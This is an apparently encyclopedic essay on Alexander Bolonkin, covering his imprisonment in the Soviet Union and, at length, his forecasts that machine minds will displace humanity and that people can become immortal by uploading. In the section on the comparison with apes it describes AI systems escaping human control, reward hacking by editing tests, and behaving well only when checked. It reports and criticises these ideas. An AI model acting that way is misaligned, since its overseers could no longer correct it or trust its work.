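# Alexander Bolonkin on electronic beings as the successors of humanity

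## Bolonkin's career and writings on electronic civilization

Alexander Bolonkin used the term "electronic civilization" for a society of thinking machines that he expected to replace biological humanity within the first decades of the twenty-first century. He predicted that computers would reach the level of the human brain, keep improving themselves, and surpass people roughly as far as people have surpassed the apes. He also thought individuals could survive this change, and never need to die, by copying the contents of their brains into chips and living in artificial bodies.

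Bolonkin (1933–2020) was a Soviet aerospace engineer who spent fifteen years in prisons, labour camps and Siberian exile. He emigrated to the United States in 1987 and resumed his research career there. From the 1990s onward he wrote about machines as humanity's successors, mostly outside refereed journals, alongside a much larger body of work on reaching space without rockets.

### Engineer and political prisoner

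Bolonkin, a native of Perm in the Urals, studied aviation engineering at Kazan and mathematics at Kiev. He earned a doctorate in aerospace engineering in Moscow in 1964 and a higher doctorate from Leningrad Polytechnic in 1971 in mathematics and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He worked on aircraft at the Antonov design bureau and on engines at Valentin Glushko's rocket company, then taught in Moscow.

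The KGB arrested Bolonkin on 21 September 1972. The best evidence for what followed comes from *A Chronicle of Current Events*, an underground bulletin in which Soviet dissidents recorded arrests, trials and conditions in the camps. Its editors were not neutral, since circulating the *Chronicle* was one of the charges against Bolonkin, but they wrote within months of the events and gave names, dates and articles of the criminal code. *Bolonkin, Balakirev & Yukhnovets case, 1973* (1973) lists seven connected arrests that September. The investigators wanted to know, among other things, who had scattered a leaflet signed by a "Citizens' Committee" around Moscow on the night of 31 May 1972.

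Bolonkin stood trial in Moscow from 19 to 23 November 1973 with Valery Balakirev, a lecturer in metallurgy. According to the Chronicle's *Bolonkin & Balakirev Trial, November 1973* (1973), the prosecution accused them of producing and distributing anti-Soviet literature, some of it on a home-made rotary press. The titles included the journal *Democrat* and a translation of *The Great Terror*, Robert Conquest's history of Stalin's purges. During the investigation, both men had talked about themselves and their acquaintances. Bolonkin later withdrew his testimony, pleaded not guilty, and demanded that the court admit the physicist Andrei Sakharov. He received four years in the camps and two in exile. Balakirev, who condemned his own activities, received a suspended sentence.

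Police arrested Bolonkin again 26 days before his exile was due to end in May 1978, this time for theft and fraud. In Buryatia, east of Lake Baikal, he had worked in a radio repair shop and sometimes repaired sets for private payment after hours. Sakharov called this completely legal and attributed the case to the KGB's wish not to let its victim go, since Bolonkin had been trying to leave the country. *Trial of Alexander Bolonkin, August 1978* (1978), also from the *Chronicle*, describes two cellmates beating him before the trial. Both told him they were acting on instructions, and one attacked him with a knife while demanding that he plead guilty. The procurator's office replied that it could not confirm any persecution. The court sentenced him to three years in a strict-regime camp (some later biographies give two years) and ordered him to repay 1,340 roubles. Sakharov appealed on his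 behalf to the mathematicians then gathering for their international congress in Helsinki.

A third trial, in February 1982, added one year's imprisonment and five years' exile. On 7 April Bolonkin repented on television. According to an anonymous contributor to the Chronicle's *In the Prisons and Camps, 1982* (1982), he had to choose between making the statement and serving fifteen more years, and officials gave him the text five minutes before the recording and allowed no changes. This second-hand report is hard to check, but it is consistent with the treatment recorded in 1978. Soviet courts overturned the two political convictions in 1990 and 1991 because they found no crime.

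During this last exile he had a room and a post as senior research officer at a technical institute, and he resumed inventing. Two Soviet patent applications on electrostatic devices and thin films date from July 1982, three months after the broadcast, and September 1983.

### Research in America

Bolonkin arrived in the United States as a political refugee. He taught at the New Jersey Institute of Technology and held research posts at NASA and in US Air Force laboratories. The bibliography of *Beam Space Propulsion* includes his 122-page 1991 book on Soviet rocket engines and several of his 1992 papers on motors and generators for use in space.

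Most of his later engineering work was on ways to reach space and fly without rockets. The bibliography of *Design of Optimal Regulators* includes titles on a rope launcher for people, a cable launcher for spacecraft, and a hypersonic launch system meant to lift 500 tons a day at a dollar a pound. The works cited in *Review of New Concepts, Ideas and Innovations in Space Towers* (2010) cover towers of solid material, inflatable towers, and towers that electric charge would hold up. In 2006, the scientific publisher Elsevier published *Non-Rocket Space Launch and Flight*, a 488-page book of such schemes.

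One of these proposals shows how he reasoned. In *AB Electronic Tubes and Quasi-Superconductivity at Room Temperature*, Bolonkin (2008) imagines a tube of thin insulating film with a positive charge on its outer surface and a gas of free electrons inside. A current through the tube would create a magnetic field that squeezes the electrons away from the wall. He sets the magnetic pressure equal to the electrostatic pressure to find the point at which the electrons no longer rub against the wall and resistance vanishes. The same equations require the electrons to move at the speed of light. Bolonkin concedes that this is impossible but considers a speed very close to it sufficient. He leaves the experiment to others and goes on to describe power lines between continents and a tower 37,000 kilometres high. His writings on electronic minds proceed similarly, introducing a general law and an extrapolated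 curve early on and ending with consequences for the whole universe.

### The writings on electronic civilization

Bolonkin dated his first book on the subject, an electronic one, to 1993. This date is a little hard to reconcile with *The twenty-first century* (Bolonkin, 1999), where he says he is still finishing a book with the same working title. Perhaps an early version circulated as a computer file while he kept revising it.

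On 8 September 1998, *Izvestia* published an interview with Bolonkin about the idea under the headline "Man is immortal!" The philosopher David Dubrovsky later summarised the interview, including its promise of immortality by 2020, and disagreed with it in *Cybernetic Immortality. Fantasy or Scientific Problem?*

The 1999 text, published in *Kybernetes*, a journal of cybernetics and systems research, is the fullest statement of the case available without buying a book. It ends with the line "Revised August 1997", but one passage mentions an IBM supercomputer of October 1998, so someone updated it later. In a note at the end, the editor explains that the journal publishes communications and forum contributions without refereeing so that they reach readers faster. The editor also invites replies, so *Kybernetes* was offering the piece for discussion. Bolonkin signed it as a NASA research associate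 and a professor in New Jersey, but those affiliations do not show that anyone reviewed his claims about minds.

A second article followed in *Kybernetes* in 2004. It is unclear from the 1999 note whether referees read it. Around the same time, Bolonkin self-published the argument as *Human Immortality and Electronic Civilization* through Lulu, a print-on-demand company. The reference list of the paper on electron tubes includes a third edition from 2006 and a 66-page edition from 2007.

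The longest treatment is *Universe, Human Immortality and Future Human Evaluation* (Bolonkin, 2011), which Elsevier published in December 2011. ("Evaluation" looks like a slip for "evolution".) The publisher's page gives both 6 and 12 December as the date, while the Texas A&M University library catalogues the book as Bolonkin (2012), in the series Elsevier Insights, under a call number for cosmology. Also in 2011, the 2045 Initiative, a Russian movement for artificial bodies, consulted Bolonkin as an expert. A late text on the "electronic resurrection" of the dead is known mainly from a 2019 summary.

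### The plan of the 2011 book

The book's opening chapters fit its classification under cosmology. The first two cover the universe, stars and planets, then atoms, nuclei and quarks. The third discusses what Bolonkin calls surprising properties of the universe and includes a section on the universe's aim and the purpose of humanity. Chapters 4 to 7 cover God, the soul, the meaning of "I" and "we", and the emotions. Chapter 6 is the first with sections devoted to artificial intelligence, including one on AI as a person.

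Chapter 8 introduces electronic civilization, and most of the rest of the book is about immortality, God and personhood. Chapter 12 is titled "The Natural Purpose of Humankind Is to Become God", and chapter 13 is about setting God in a computer network. The main text ends with a general summary. The first of three appendices is an open statement to the President of the United States and the heads of all other governments.

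The origin of Chapter 8 is the easiest to trace. Its title is the main phrase in the 1999 article's title, and its first eight sections use the article's eight headings in the same order, from "The Law of Increasing Complexity" to "What Will Happen with Humanity?", with only a summary added. Bolonkin claims in this law that self-copying systems give rise to ever more complex ones while outer conditions stay constant. The chapter therefore seems to be a version, possibly revised, of an unrefereed 1999 communication, published twelve years later in a scientific publisher's book.

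Other chapters look like separate essays too. "What Is God?" is the title of both chapter 4 and a section in chapter 12. Chapters 8 and 11 each have a section on electronic society, and chapter 11 opens with a description of the author's previous works. The advantages of electronic life come up in chapters 10, 11 and 16. A book planned as a single argument would probably not start over so often. It is unclear from the headings whether Bolonkin's reasons changed between versions, so the 1999 article is the safer source for them.

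### What the terms mean

Mind uploading means moving or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Cybernetic immortality is a person's endless survival on something other than a living body. Both ideas predate the *Kybernetes* article. *Cybernetic Immortality*, a 1993 Principia Cybernetica Web page by Cliff Joslyn, Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen, starts from the view that a human being is a certain organization of matter, which could survive a change in the material. In one gradual route they imagine, a computer works with its user for so long that it can anticipate the user's every reaction, and the computer's half of the partnership continues after the user dies. Bolonkin cites Turchin among his few references, but his view is simpler. He holds that a personality is only the sum of the information in the brain, so uploading means recording that information somewhere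 more durable.

Bolonkin uses his own term, "E-brain", for an electronic brain that equals or exceeds the human one. He includes the robots that carry out its commands, so an E-brain can act in the world as well as calculate. When a person's brain information is transferred to such a machine, he calls the result an "E-man" or "E-creature". By 2011 he was also using "E-human" and "E-being". "E-being" is the most useful of these terms because it covers any mind that runs on electronics in an artificial body, whether or not it began as a human being.

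Bolonkin's broad terms for electronic beings obscure whether those beings were once human. In the 1999 article, the "E-man" is a particular person, such as an old dictator who has escaped death by copying himself into chips. The "E-creatures" that later dig up the Earth's surface for minerals include machines that other machines have built, with no human past. Elsevier's description of the book even applies "E-humans" and "E-beings" to the "intellectual robots" that will replace humanity.

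### Replacement and transformation

Bolonkin uses the same vocabulary to make two separate claims. The first is that machines will outgrow us and take over the Earth, and that biological humanity will come to an end. The second is that a human being can turn into an electronic one and go on living as the same person.

Neither claim implies the other. If machines displaced humanity but copying a brain produced only a good likeness of its owner, everyone would die, and the electronic civilization would contain only convincing copies of some of them. If uploading worked perfectly but the machines never became able to displace humanity, or never wanted to, some people would live on in chips and the rest would carry on as before. The two claims also depend on different evidence. Replacement depends on how capable machines become, what they want, and whether anybody can restrain them, while transformation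 depends on what a person is and whether any instrument could read one out of a living brain.

Bolonkin moves between the two without marking the change. In the abstract of the 1999 article, he warns of a danger that will destroy all humanity, with no hope that anyone will be saved. In the last section, a small remnant of humanity lives on in zoos and reservations, while some hundreds or thousands of leaders, top scientists and very rich people become immortal as E-creatures. In the next sentence, he says the price will fall and most people in the industrial countries will be able to afford the same. "Destroy" is a strange word for what happens to these people if they survive the change as themselves, and if they don't, the immortality he describes is worth little.

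The two claims are connected at one point in his argument. Bolonkin expects rulers to pay for the E-brain because they hope it will make them immortal, so the hope of transformation helps bring about the replacement. This could happen even if the E-brain couldn't make them immortal, as long as they believed it would.

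## The argument that machine minds will displace humanity

In the 1999 article, Bolonkin argues for the replacement of humanity in scattered steps, among historical examples and questions to imagined opponents. Put in order, the steps are:

1. Systems that copy themselves give rise to more complex systems, as long as outer conditions stay constant.
2. Each new level of complexity uses the levels below it or destroys them.
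3. Computers begin the level above humanity.
4. Computers will reach the abilities of the human brain and then keep improving themselves.
5. A higher mind never serves a lower one, so people will not be able to control the machines.
6. No state can stop this development, because more advanced rivals will conquer any state that abstains.

Bolonkin presents all of this as a consequence of the law of increasing complexity, which he calls the fundamental law of nature. His argument depends on the law less than he thinks. If machines surpass people and escape control, and nobody can halt their development, they may well displace us whether or not nature tends towards complexity. The law adds certainty to the argument by allowing Bolonkin to say that attempts to slow technology down will always fail.

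### What the law says

In Bolonkin's account, a system that reproduces without limit spreads until it fills the available space, then becomes the base for something more complex. Self-copying organic molecules gave rise to micro-organisms, micro-organisms to plants, plants to herbivores, and herbivores to predators. Humans stand at the top and use everything below them, including lifeless matter. The article does not define complexity or give a way to measure it.

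It is also unclear whether the law concerns the average system or the most complex one. The levels in the 1999 article suggest the most complex. But according to the publisher's summary of Bolonkin's 2011 book, "every self-copying system" tends to be more complex than the one before, which would raise the average too. The history of life does not fit this second version well. *Beyond the Second Law* states that for every complex multicellular organism, a dozen species have evolved into simpler forms that live off it as parasites.

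Bolonkin adds that when one system gains complexity, others lose it, and he thinks this keeps the law consistent with the physics of entropy, or disorder. But physics doesn't require other systems to lose complexity. A plant, for example, can build ordered tissue by absorbing sunlight and giving off heat, without making any other organism simpler.

### Copying molecules that became shorter

The best-known experiment on copying under steady conditions produced the opposite of what the law predicts. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, took the RNA that carries the genes of a bacterial virus and put it in a test tube with building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube of the same ingredients, and they repeated this for 74 transfers. The RNA no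 longer had to produce a virus, and shorter molecules finished copying sooner. By the end, it had lost 83 per cent of its length and was multiplying 15 times as fast. It had also lost all three of its original genes, as *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* explains, but kept the stretch that the enzyme recognises.

Some later accounts report a larger reduction. *Viruses and Evolution* reports that the RNA shrank from 4,217 bases to 218 in 74 rounds. The figure of 218 is not in the 1967 paper and probably belongs to another variant, since a loss of 83 per cent would leave about 700 bases.

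By the ninth transfer, smaller molecules had replaced the full-length RNA in the product. The experimenters kept the copying time at 20 minutes for the first 13 reactions, then cut it in steps to 5 minutes to favour the fastest molecules. Bolonkin could object that conditions were not constant, but the full-length RNA had disappeared before the experimenters shortened the copying time.

A better objection is that the supplied enzyme, not the RNA itself, did the copying, as *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out. A later experiment comes closer to what Bolonkin had in mind. In *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, the starting RNA carried the gene for the main part of its own copying enzyme, and the researchers let it multiply in tiny droplets of water in oil. Parasitic RNAs without a working gene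 appeared on their own and used the hosts' enzyme. Over time the single starting RNA diversified into several kinds of host and parasite, and the system as a whole became more complex, partly because some of its members had lost complexity.

### Programs that became more complex

Bolonkin's best support comes from computer simulations. In *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) also write of a "law of increasing complexity" for self-copying systems in a fixed environment, though they do not cite him. They filled a computer's memory with 3,600 small programs that copied themselves with occasional errors. Each program had 100 instructions, drawn from a set of 28. Programs that could do useful calculations received more processor time and so multiplied faster.

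Their measure of complexity is the amount of information a program holds about its environment:

C = ℓ − Σ H(i)

Here ℓ is the program's length and H(i) is the variability of position i across the population. H is 1 where any instruction would do and 0 where only one works, so C is roughly the number of positions that matter. In one evolutionary jump that they examined closely, C rose from 49.4 to 55.0. Information builds up in a fixed environment because selection removes errors that spoil useful instructions and keeps new instructions that help.

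Adami and colleagues say this result holds only if the population is large and reproduces asexually, and a program's success depends only on its own code. Simple environments produce only simple genomes, and they argue that the RNA shrank because it had almost nothing to gain in the test tube from carrying more information. *Origins of Life* (2017) likewise concludes that a trend towards complexity needs a complex, information-rich environment as well as self-copying. Auerbach and Bongard (2014), in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, obtained a similar result with virtual machines that evolved to move about. When complexity was penalised, more complex bodies evolved in complex environments than in a simple one.

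So a version of the law holds for some self-copying systems in rich, stable environments, but that is far from establishing Bolonkin's levels. A program with six more useful instructions is a better program of the same kind, and nothing in the simulation differs from it in the way an animal differs from a plant.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould offered an explanation of complex life that needs no such law. He compared evolution to a drunkard's walk beside a wall. Life began about as simple as it could be, so lineages that wandered at random had more room to become complex than to become simpler. The maximum complexity of life would then rise over time even if no lineage tended to become more complex, and most life could stay simple. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) reproduces this pattern in simulation. The population spread out from its simple ancestors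 without natural selection, but clustered around the levels of complexity that worked when selection was present.

Gould's account does not cover every case, since Auerbach and Bongard's machines gained more complexity than chance would produce. But if it is right about life on Earth, humans are at the far end of a wide range of complexity, and nothing in biology requires evolution to produce a successor.

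### A law of increasing functional information

Bolonkin's idea resembles a more recent proposal by Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023). In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, they propose a law that a system's functional information increases when many different arrangements of it undergo selection for some function. They define functional information as I = −log₂ F, where F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform the function at least as well as a chosen standard. If one in 1,024 possible RNA sequences speeds up a certain reaction by at least the chosen amount, the functional information is 10 bits. The idea has found some acceptance, and *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, a recent review, treats the law as evidence that evolution has a direction.

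The law proposed by Wong and colleagues is less like Bolonkin's than it first appears. They do not require copying, and they apply their law to stars and minerals as well as to life. They also expect functional information to grow when new arrangements become possible or selection becomes more demanding, and they note that evolution may slow down where an environment hardly changes. Bolonkin, however, says growth requires constant conditions. Perhaps he meant only that conditions must stay good enough for copying to continue, which would remove most of the conflict.

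Spiegelman's RNA fits the 2023 law more easily, because a molecule can lose old functions while it gets better at the one being selected for. But Wong and colleagues concede that nobody can yet calculate functional information for most complex systems, so the law is hard to test where it would matter most.

### Whether higher levels destroy lower ones

Bacteria are the obvious problem for the claim that each level uses up or destroys the ones below. They are older than plants and animals and still thrive everywhere, including inside us. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues, who proposed the functional-information law, agree with a critic in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* (2024) that bacteria are extraordinarily successful, and say that complexity can rise while simple forms remain widespread. Animals that wiped out plants would starve. The rise of a more complex level therefore does not entail the extinction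 of simpler ones.

Bolonkin reasonably replies that microbes, unlike humans, multiply fast and adapt to almost anything. Besides, animals spare plants as a whole because they need them. Electronic beings would need minerals and territory but no food or air, so a machine civilization could survive without the living world, which no animal can do.

But that reply concerns what machines would need and want, and no longer rests on a general law about levels. *Evolutionary Perspectives on Human-Artificial Intelligence Convergence* suggests another possibility, in which humans and AI integrate into new forms of organisation and complexity grows through their combination.

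### Computers as the next level

Bolonkin himself defines the main difference between living and technical systems as the ability of living systems to reproduce without limit. The computers of 1999 could not do this, since people designed them and factories built them. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026), a mathematical treatment of self-reproduction, would not count objects that their environment merely copies as self-reproducing. Anyone who dismisses Spiegelman's RNA because an enzyme copied it must exclude computers by the same standard.

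Bolonkin can answer that his law requires only the lower level to reproduce, and that humans, the level that gave rise to computers, do reproduce. But his later picture of machines spreading across the Earth and into space requires them to build more of themselves. Software is easy to copy, but it is harder for a machine to make its own chips, motors and power supply from raw materials. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) attributes the basic difficulty to a tradeoff: the simpler the materials a machine starts from, the more it must be able to do, and the more complex it becomes to copy. Machines could avoid this by taking over human industry, but they would then depend on it for a while.

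### The computing arithmetic

Bolonkin reports that computer speed and memory double every three to five years and that both grew a millionfold in 50 years, but these figures are inconsistent.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 50 years | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 | about 1,000 times |
| 3 years | 16.7 | about 100,000 times |
| 2.5 years | 20 | about 1 million times |

Bolonkin's mistake is probably in the doubling time. He gives the first computers fewer than 100 operations a second and the personal computers of his day more than 100 million, which is indeed at least a million times as many. The mistake makes progress look slower than it was, which weakens his case.

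Bolonkin's date for when computers would match the brain is less well supported. He expected them to have the brain's capabilities by the end of the twentieth century, yet in the same paragraph he gives them one and a half or two centuries to cover the path that biological humanity took. He also equates a human brain with a supercomputer that performs a trillion operations a second. He reports that Intel built one in December 1996, so by that measure computers had matched the brain before the article appeared.

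UC Davis' *Our Cyborg Future* quotes a much higher estimate from the researchers Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, of up to 10¹⁷ nerve impulses a second in one brain. A nerve impulse is not the same as a computer operation, but if we treat them as equal, matching a brain would take a machine 100,000 times as fast as Intel's, or about 17 more doublings in speed. At one doubling every 2.5 years, such a machine would arrive around 2038. At Bolonkin's stated rate, it would arrive between 2046 and 2079.

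Speed alone does little to show that machines will displace humanity, because even a fast computer needs the right program to do anything a person does. Bolonkin hardly discusses where the programs would come from.

### Self-improvement and the forecast

His wider forecast has held up better. He expected the danger to arrive in 20 to 30 years, which means 2017 to 2027 counting from his August 1997 revision, or 2019 to 2029 counting from publication. As of late 2026, AI systems do much of what he described. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. For the best models, that length has grown from seconds in 2019 to hours.

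Bolonkin also expected machine minds to work together on a problem and immediately share what they knew. Developers now run teams of AI agents that divide a task among themselves and pass on their results.

Bolonkin claims that machines will improve themselves millions of times faster than natural selection improves the brain, but ordinary engineering is already that fast. It matters more whether machines add to the progress that people would make unaided. They do, since AI models now write much of the code at the companies that develop them.

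Machines already help make better machines, so this premise looks much stronger than it did in 1999. But they do it inside companies that people own and direct, and there is no electronic civilization yet. The forecast of displacement by the late 2020s now depends on whether that control lasts.

### The comparison with apes

Bolonkin asks those who hope to stay in control of machine minds whether apes could have kept humans under control, given the chance. He thinks they could not, because a cleverer being can always find a way out. He also dismisses rules like those imagined by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, under which robots must put human safety before their own. We do not serve apes, he says, and we experiment on them when it suits us.

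The comparison with apes is some evidence about machines' ability but very little about their motives. Apes did not design humans or choose what humans would want, whereas people choose the material an AI system learns from, reward some of its behaviour and discourage the rest, and test it before release. A machine clever enough to escape might have no reason to. Bolonkin comes close to this objection when he imagines a reader who looks forward to robot servants without human desires. He answers that the machines will keep improving, but this again concerns only their ability.

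The claim that a more intelligent being never serves a less intelligent one is also false, since parents get up at night to care for babies and many people plan their day around a dog's needs.

Bolonkin can base a better reply on the law, from which he derives a struggle for existence in which complex systems tend to copy themselves into all the space they can reach. If AI systems multiply and compete, those that preserve and spread themselves will become more common, whatever their designers intended. The strength of this effect depends on who selects the systems. At present developers and customers do most of the selecting, and they mostly select for usefulness.

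The other reply is that developers still can't reliably shape an AI's aims. Training rewards behaviour that developers can measure, and a model may earn the reward in a way nobody intended. For instance, a model rewarded for passing a program's tests sometimes alters the tests instead of repairing the program. Developers would also have to use training to instil a rule like Asimov's, so a model might follow the rule while they were checking and break it elsewhere.

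These are failures of current methods, and they make the danger real. Bolonkin needs more than that, because he says control is impossible.

### Whether anyone can slow down

Finally, Bolonkin argues that a country that restricts the technology will fall behind and that more advanced countries will conquer it, as Europe conquered the Americas. He adds that a dictator could make the final jump in secret and use the E-brain to take over the world, tempted partly by the hope of personal immortality.

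The American example is a poor fit because the peoples of the Americas had not chosen to give up guns and ships. A state that stops alone does take a risk, but it does not follow that states cannot stop together.

This step is also in tension with the comparison with apes. If a higher mind never serves a lower one, no dictator can use an E-brain for conquest, at least not for long. Bolonkin admits that the victorious dictator may end up enslaved. Rulers who understood this would have a strong reason to agree to halt the race. The race would continue only if they misjudged the danger or expected large gains from machines still weak enough to obey. Both are plausible. Bolonkin suggests that the first E-brains might do people favours to attract leaders, and a military advantage from weaker systems could keep the race going until control was lost.

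In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, whose signatories included employees of AI companies. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a halt if the laboratories would not quickly agree to one. Bolonkin thought such an agreement impossible, and no pause followed, but one unanswered appeal does not prove him right. States could also agree to slow the technology without giving it up, and his warning about states that abstain would then apply only in part.

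Such an agreement could still fail because of competition. A developer loses little by delaying briefly if every leading rival does the same, but rather more if one does not.

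## Electronic persons and the promise of immortality

Bolonkin's case for immortality rests on his definition of a personality as the sum of the information in the brain. In the 1999 article, he counts knowledge, memories, life experience and "programs of thinking" as information, and by 2011 he was describing the soul in the same way. If he is right, a person does not depend on a particular brain, and people die only because the information in their brains has not been copied.

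### Backups, bodies and travel

Bolonkin thinks chips could hold a person's information for thousands of years, and a failing chip's contents could go onto a newer one. If an E-being were completely destroyed, he says, it could rebuild itself from standard parts and reload its memory from a duplicate kept in a special storehouse. It could also change bodies. Because it wouldn't need to eat or breathe, it could walk along the sea floor or live in space, with small radioisotope batteries to power its brain and nuclear engines to move its limbs.

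The definition supports only the claim about copying. Whether the hardware would be so hardy is an engineering question. Chips need electricity and cooling, and radiation corrupts their memory. The radioisotope generator on NASA's Perseverance rover weighs about 45 kilograms and supplied about 110 watts when new, which is less than a modest graphics card uses. Better designs might run on that much power, since a human brain uses about 20 watts.

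Bolonkin also expected E-beings to travel as signals. Receivers in distant parts of the universe would pick up the information and build the E-being there. A signal would reach the nearest star beyond the Sun in a little over four years, but a receiver would first have to travel there much more slowly. Sending a signal also leaves the original in place, so the E-being would then exist in both places.

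### The dying dictator

Bolonkin expects the hope of immortality to make rulers pay for the E-brain. In his scenario, an E-brain promises a dying old dictator, or a rich man, that it will record everything in his brain. The dictator gladly hands over the state's resources and offers the best scientists at home and abroad the same reward of becoming E-beings when they begin to die.

An E-brain has to exist before it can make this offer, so the offer can't explain who paid for the first one. To explain that, Bolonkin has to assume that people will spend heavily on the mere prospect of immortality.

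Popular Science's *Billionaires* (2012) describes a letter from Dmitry Itskov, the Russian media owner behind the 2045 Initiative, to the 1,266 people on the Forbes list of billionaires. Itskov urged them to fund research and offered the prospect of moving their minds into artificial avatars by 2045. Rulers are interested in longer lives too. In September 2025, a microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both 72, talking about old age. Putin predicted that biotechnology would soon allow people to keep replacing their organs, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality*.

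Bolonkin was right that old and powerful men want more time, but these two were discussing transplants. The race he feared did begin, but the desire for a longer life played little part in it. The money for advanced AI has come mostly from companies and investors who expect to sell it.

### Reading out a brain

The first route to an E-being is to read the contents of a brain and write them into chips. The 1999 article takes the necessary instrument for granted. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, a paper from the same decade, is more specific about what to record, listing the connections between brain cells and the properties of the synapses, where the cells meet. A large computer would then run the result. The paper notes that neither the recording devices nor big enough computers existed.

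Bolonkin came to agree about the devices. A section heading in the 2011 book calls this kind of rewriting "impossible to do with current technology", and the publisher's description of his alternative stresses that it would not damage the brain. Electrodes are inadequate in both respects, because they have to be inserted into the tissue and each picks up only the cells near its tip. The implant made by the American company Neuralink has 1,024 electrodes, while the brain has about 86 billion neurons.

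He also rejected artificial neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on connected brain cells. His reason is less clear, but it may have been much the same. Even a network of the right size could not reproduce a particular person without the strengths of that person's connections, which would have to come from the brain.

Brain mapping has advanced a lot since then. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, about 140,000 neurons, and a computer model based on the map correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and trigger feeding. In April 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A human brain has roughly 1.2 million times that volume. The researchers also had to cut the dead mouse's tissue into more than 25,000 slices, so using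 this method on a living person would kill them.

Brain simulation is further along than brain mapping. In late 2025 researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons. But they built the model from data on many animals, and it does not reproduce the cortex of any individual mouse.

### Recording a life

Bolonkin came to prefer a second route, which leaves the brain alone. A machine records everything a person senses and does, and a program then works out the rules behind the person's decisions.

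The patent application *Method of Recording and Saving of Human Soul for Human Immortality* describes the equipment. The application is almost certainly Bolonkin's, since its abstract closely matches the publisher's description of his book. The user wears a tiny video camera on the head and carries a microphone, a clock, a small computer and a portable memory. Sensors record the body's state and position. From time to time, the portable memory transfers its contents to a large permanent store, which is protected so that others can't read it.

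This half of the plan is now easy. Eighty years of waking life, at 16 hours a day, is about 1.7 billion seconds. Video of all that time, compressed to one megabit per second, would take up roughly 210 terabytes, which fits on about ten large hard disks.

The other half is turning the record into a mind, and neither of the application's two main claims explains how to do it. *Digital Immortality*, a Microsoft paper, distinguishes "one-way" immortality, in which a person's ideas and experiences reach the future but nothing comes back, from "two-way" immortality, in which the artefact goes on learning and can hold a conversation. Bolonkin wanted two-way immortality, but his recorder provides only the one-way kind.

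*Soul Computing* (2026), a proposal for rebuilding personalities from data, lists several necessary steps as unsolved, including extracting a person's traits from sparse records of different kinds and keeping the personality consistent over long periods. Its designers also have no way to measure whether the result is conscious.

Passive recording also misses a good deal. Alexey Turchin, a Russian transhumanist (not the Valentin Turchin whom Bolonkin cites), records much of his own life but told Vice that such recordings don't capture a person's identity. The long guide *Digital Immortality*, which shares its title with the Microsoft paper, therefore adds methods to draw out what passive recording misses, including dream diaries, video interviews, written childhood memories and stream-of-consciousness writing.

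### Electronic resurrection

Late in life, Bolonkin extended the second route to people who had died before anyone could record them. A program would reconstruct them from the documents they left behind.

Turchin had a similar idea as a teenager in the early 1990s, when a girl at his school died. He planned to interview her classmates and friends and feed everything they knew about her into a supercomputer. The plan failed, partly because no computer could emulate a brain and partly because there was little information about her before social networks. In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov later surveyed every method they could find that does not contradict current science and concluded that none is possible yet.

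Reconstructing the dead is harder than modelling the living because the dead cannot talk to the model and point out its mistakes. Only the surviving evidence remains, so a convincing invention would look the same as a correct guess.

### Whether behaviour fixes a mind

Even a perfect record might fit many different minds. A man who always refuses wine may dislike the taste, belong to a religion that forbids it, or be a recovering alcoholic. The record of his dinners is the same in each case, but he would react differently to a wine-flavoured sauce.

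Many different rules can fit even a nearly complete record of a person's answers. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe every situation a person can face, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations, and the person answers yes or no in each. If the record covers 1,000 of them, 24 remain open, so 2²⁴ rules, or about 16.8 million, fit the record perfectly.

Bolonkin could fairly reply that people answer from habits and reasons and have a great deal in common, so a program can discard most of those 16.8 million rules as absurd. Park, Zou and colleagues tested something close to this in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it answer a social survey in each person's place. The model gave the same answer as the person about 69 per cent of the time. When people retook the survey two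 weeks later, they repeated their answers only 81 per cent of the time, so the model was about 85 per cent as accurate as they were at reproducing their original answers.

That is impressive for two hours of talk, but the model reached 71 per cent on the same scale when given only a person's age, sex, race and political views, so these general facts account for much of the likeness. Survey opinions are also a small part of a person's mind. A lifetime of video would surely produce a closer match, though it is hard to say how much closer. Even a program that matched every answer could work quite differently inside.

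This may not matter much to the people left behind. The physicist Olga Chernavskaya, in *On the Possibility of the Digital Re-creation of a Personality* (2025, in Russian), thinks engineers can come fairly close to "immortality for others", meaning a re-creation that serves the people around the person, whereas Bolonkin promised immortality to the person who had paid for it.

### Dubrovsky's objection

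Dubrovsky argues against that promise. He doubts that anyone could copy all the information in a brain, because nobody knows how to do it or even what "all the information" means in an organ with so many levels of organisation. Even if a chip held all the information about a person, he says, that would be no different in principle from writing it all down in a book. Publishers could print any number of copies, and a transmitter could beam the book into space at the speed of light, but there would still be no one there who thinks, acts and is aware of being someone.

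In Dubrovsky's view, Bolonkin's electronic man lacks "subjective reality", his term for conscious experience from the point of view of the one who has it. It lapses in dreamless sleep or a coma, and it always belongs to a particular self with a history. Dubrovsky locates its basis in what he calls the brain's Ego-system, which organises and controls itself and in which looping processes combine information from the senses, memory and motivation.

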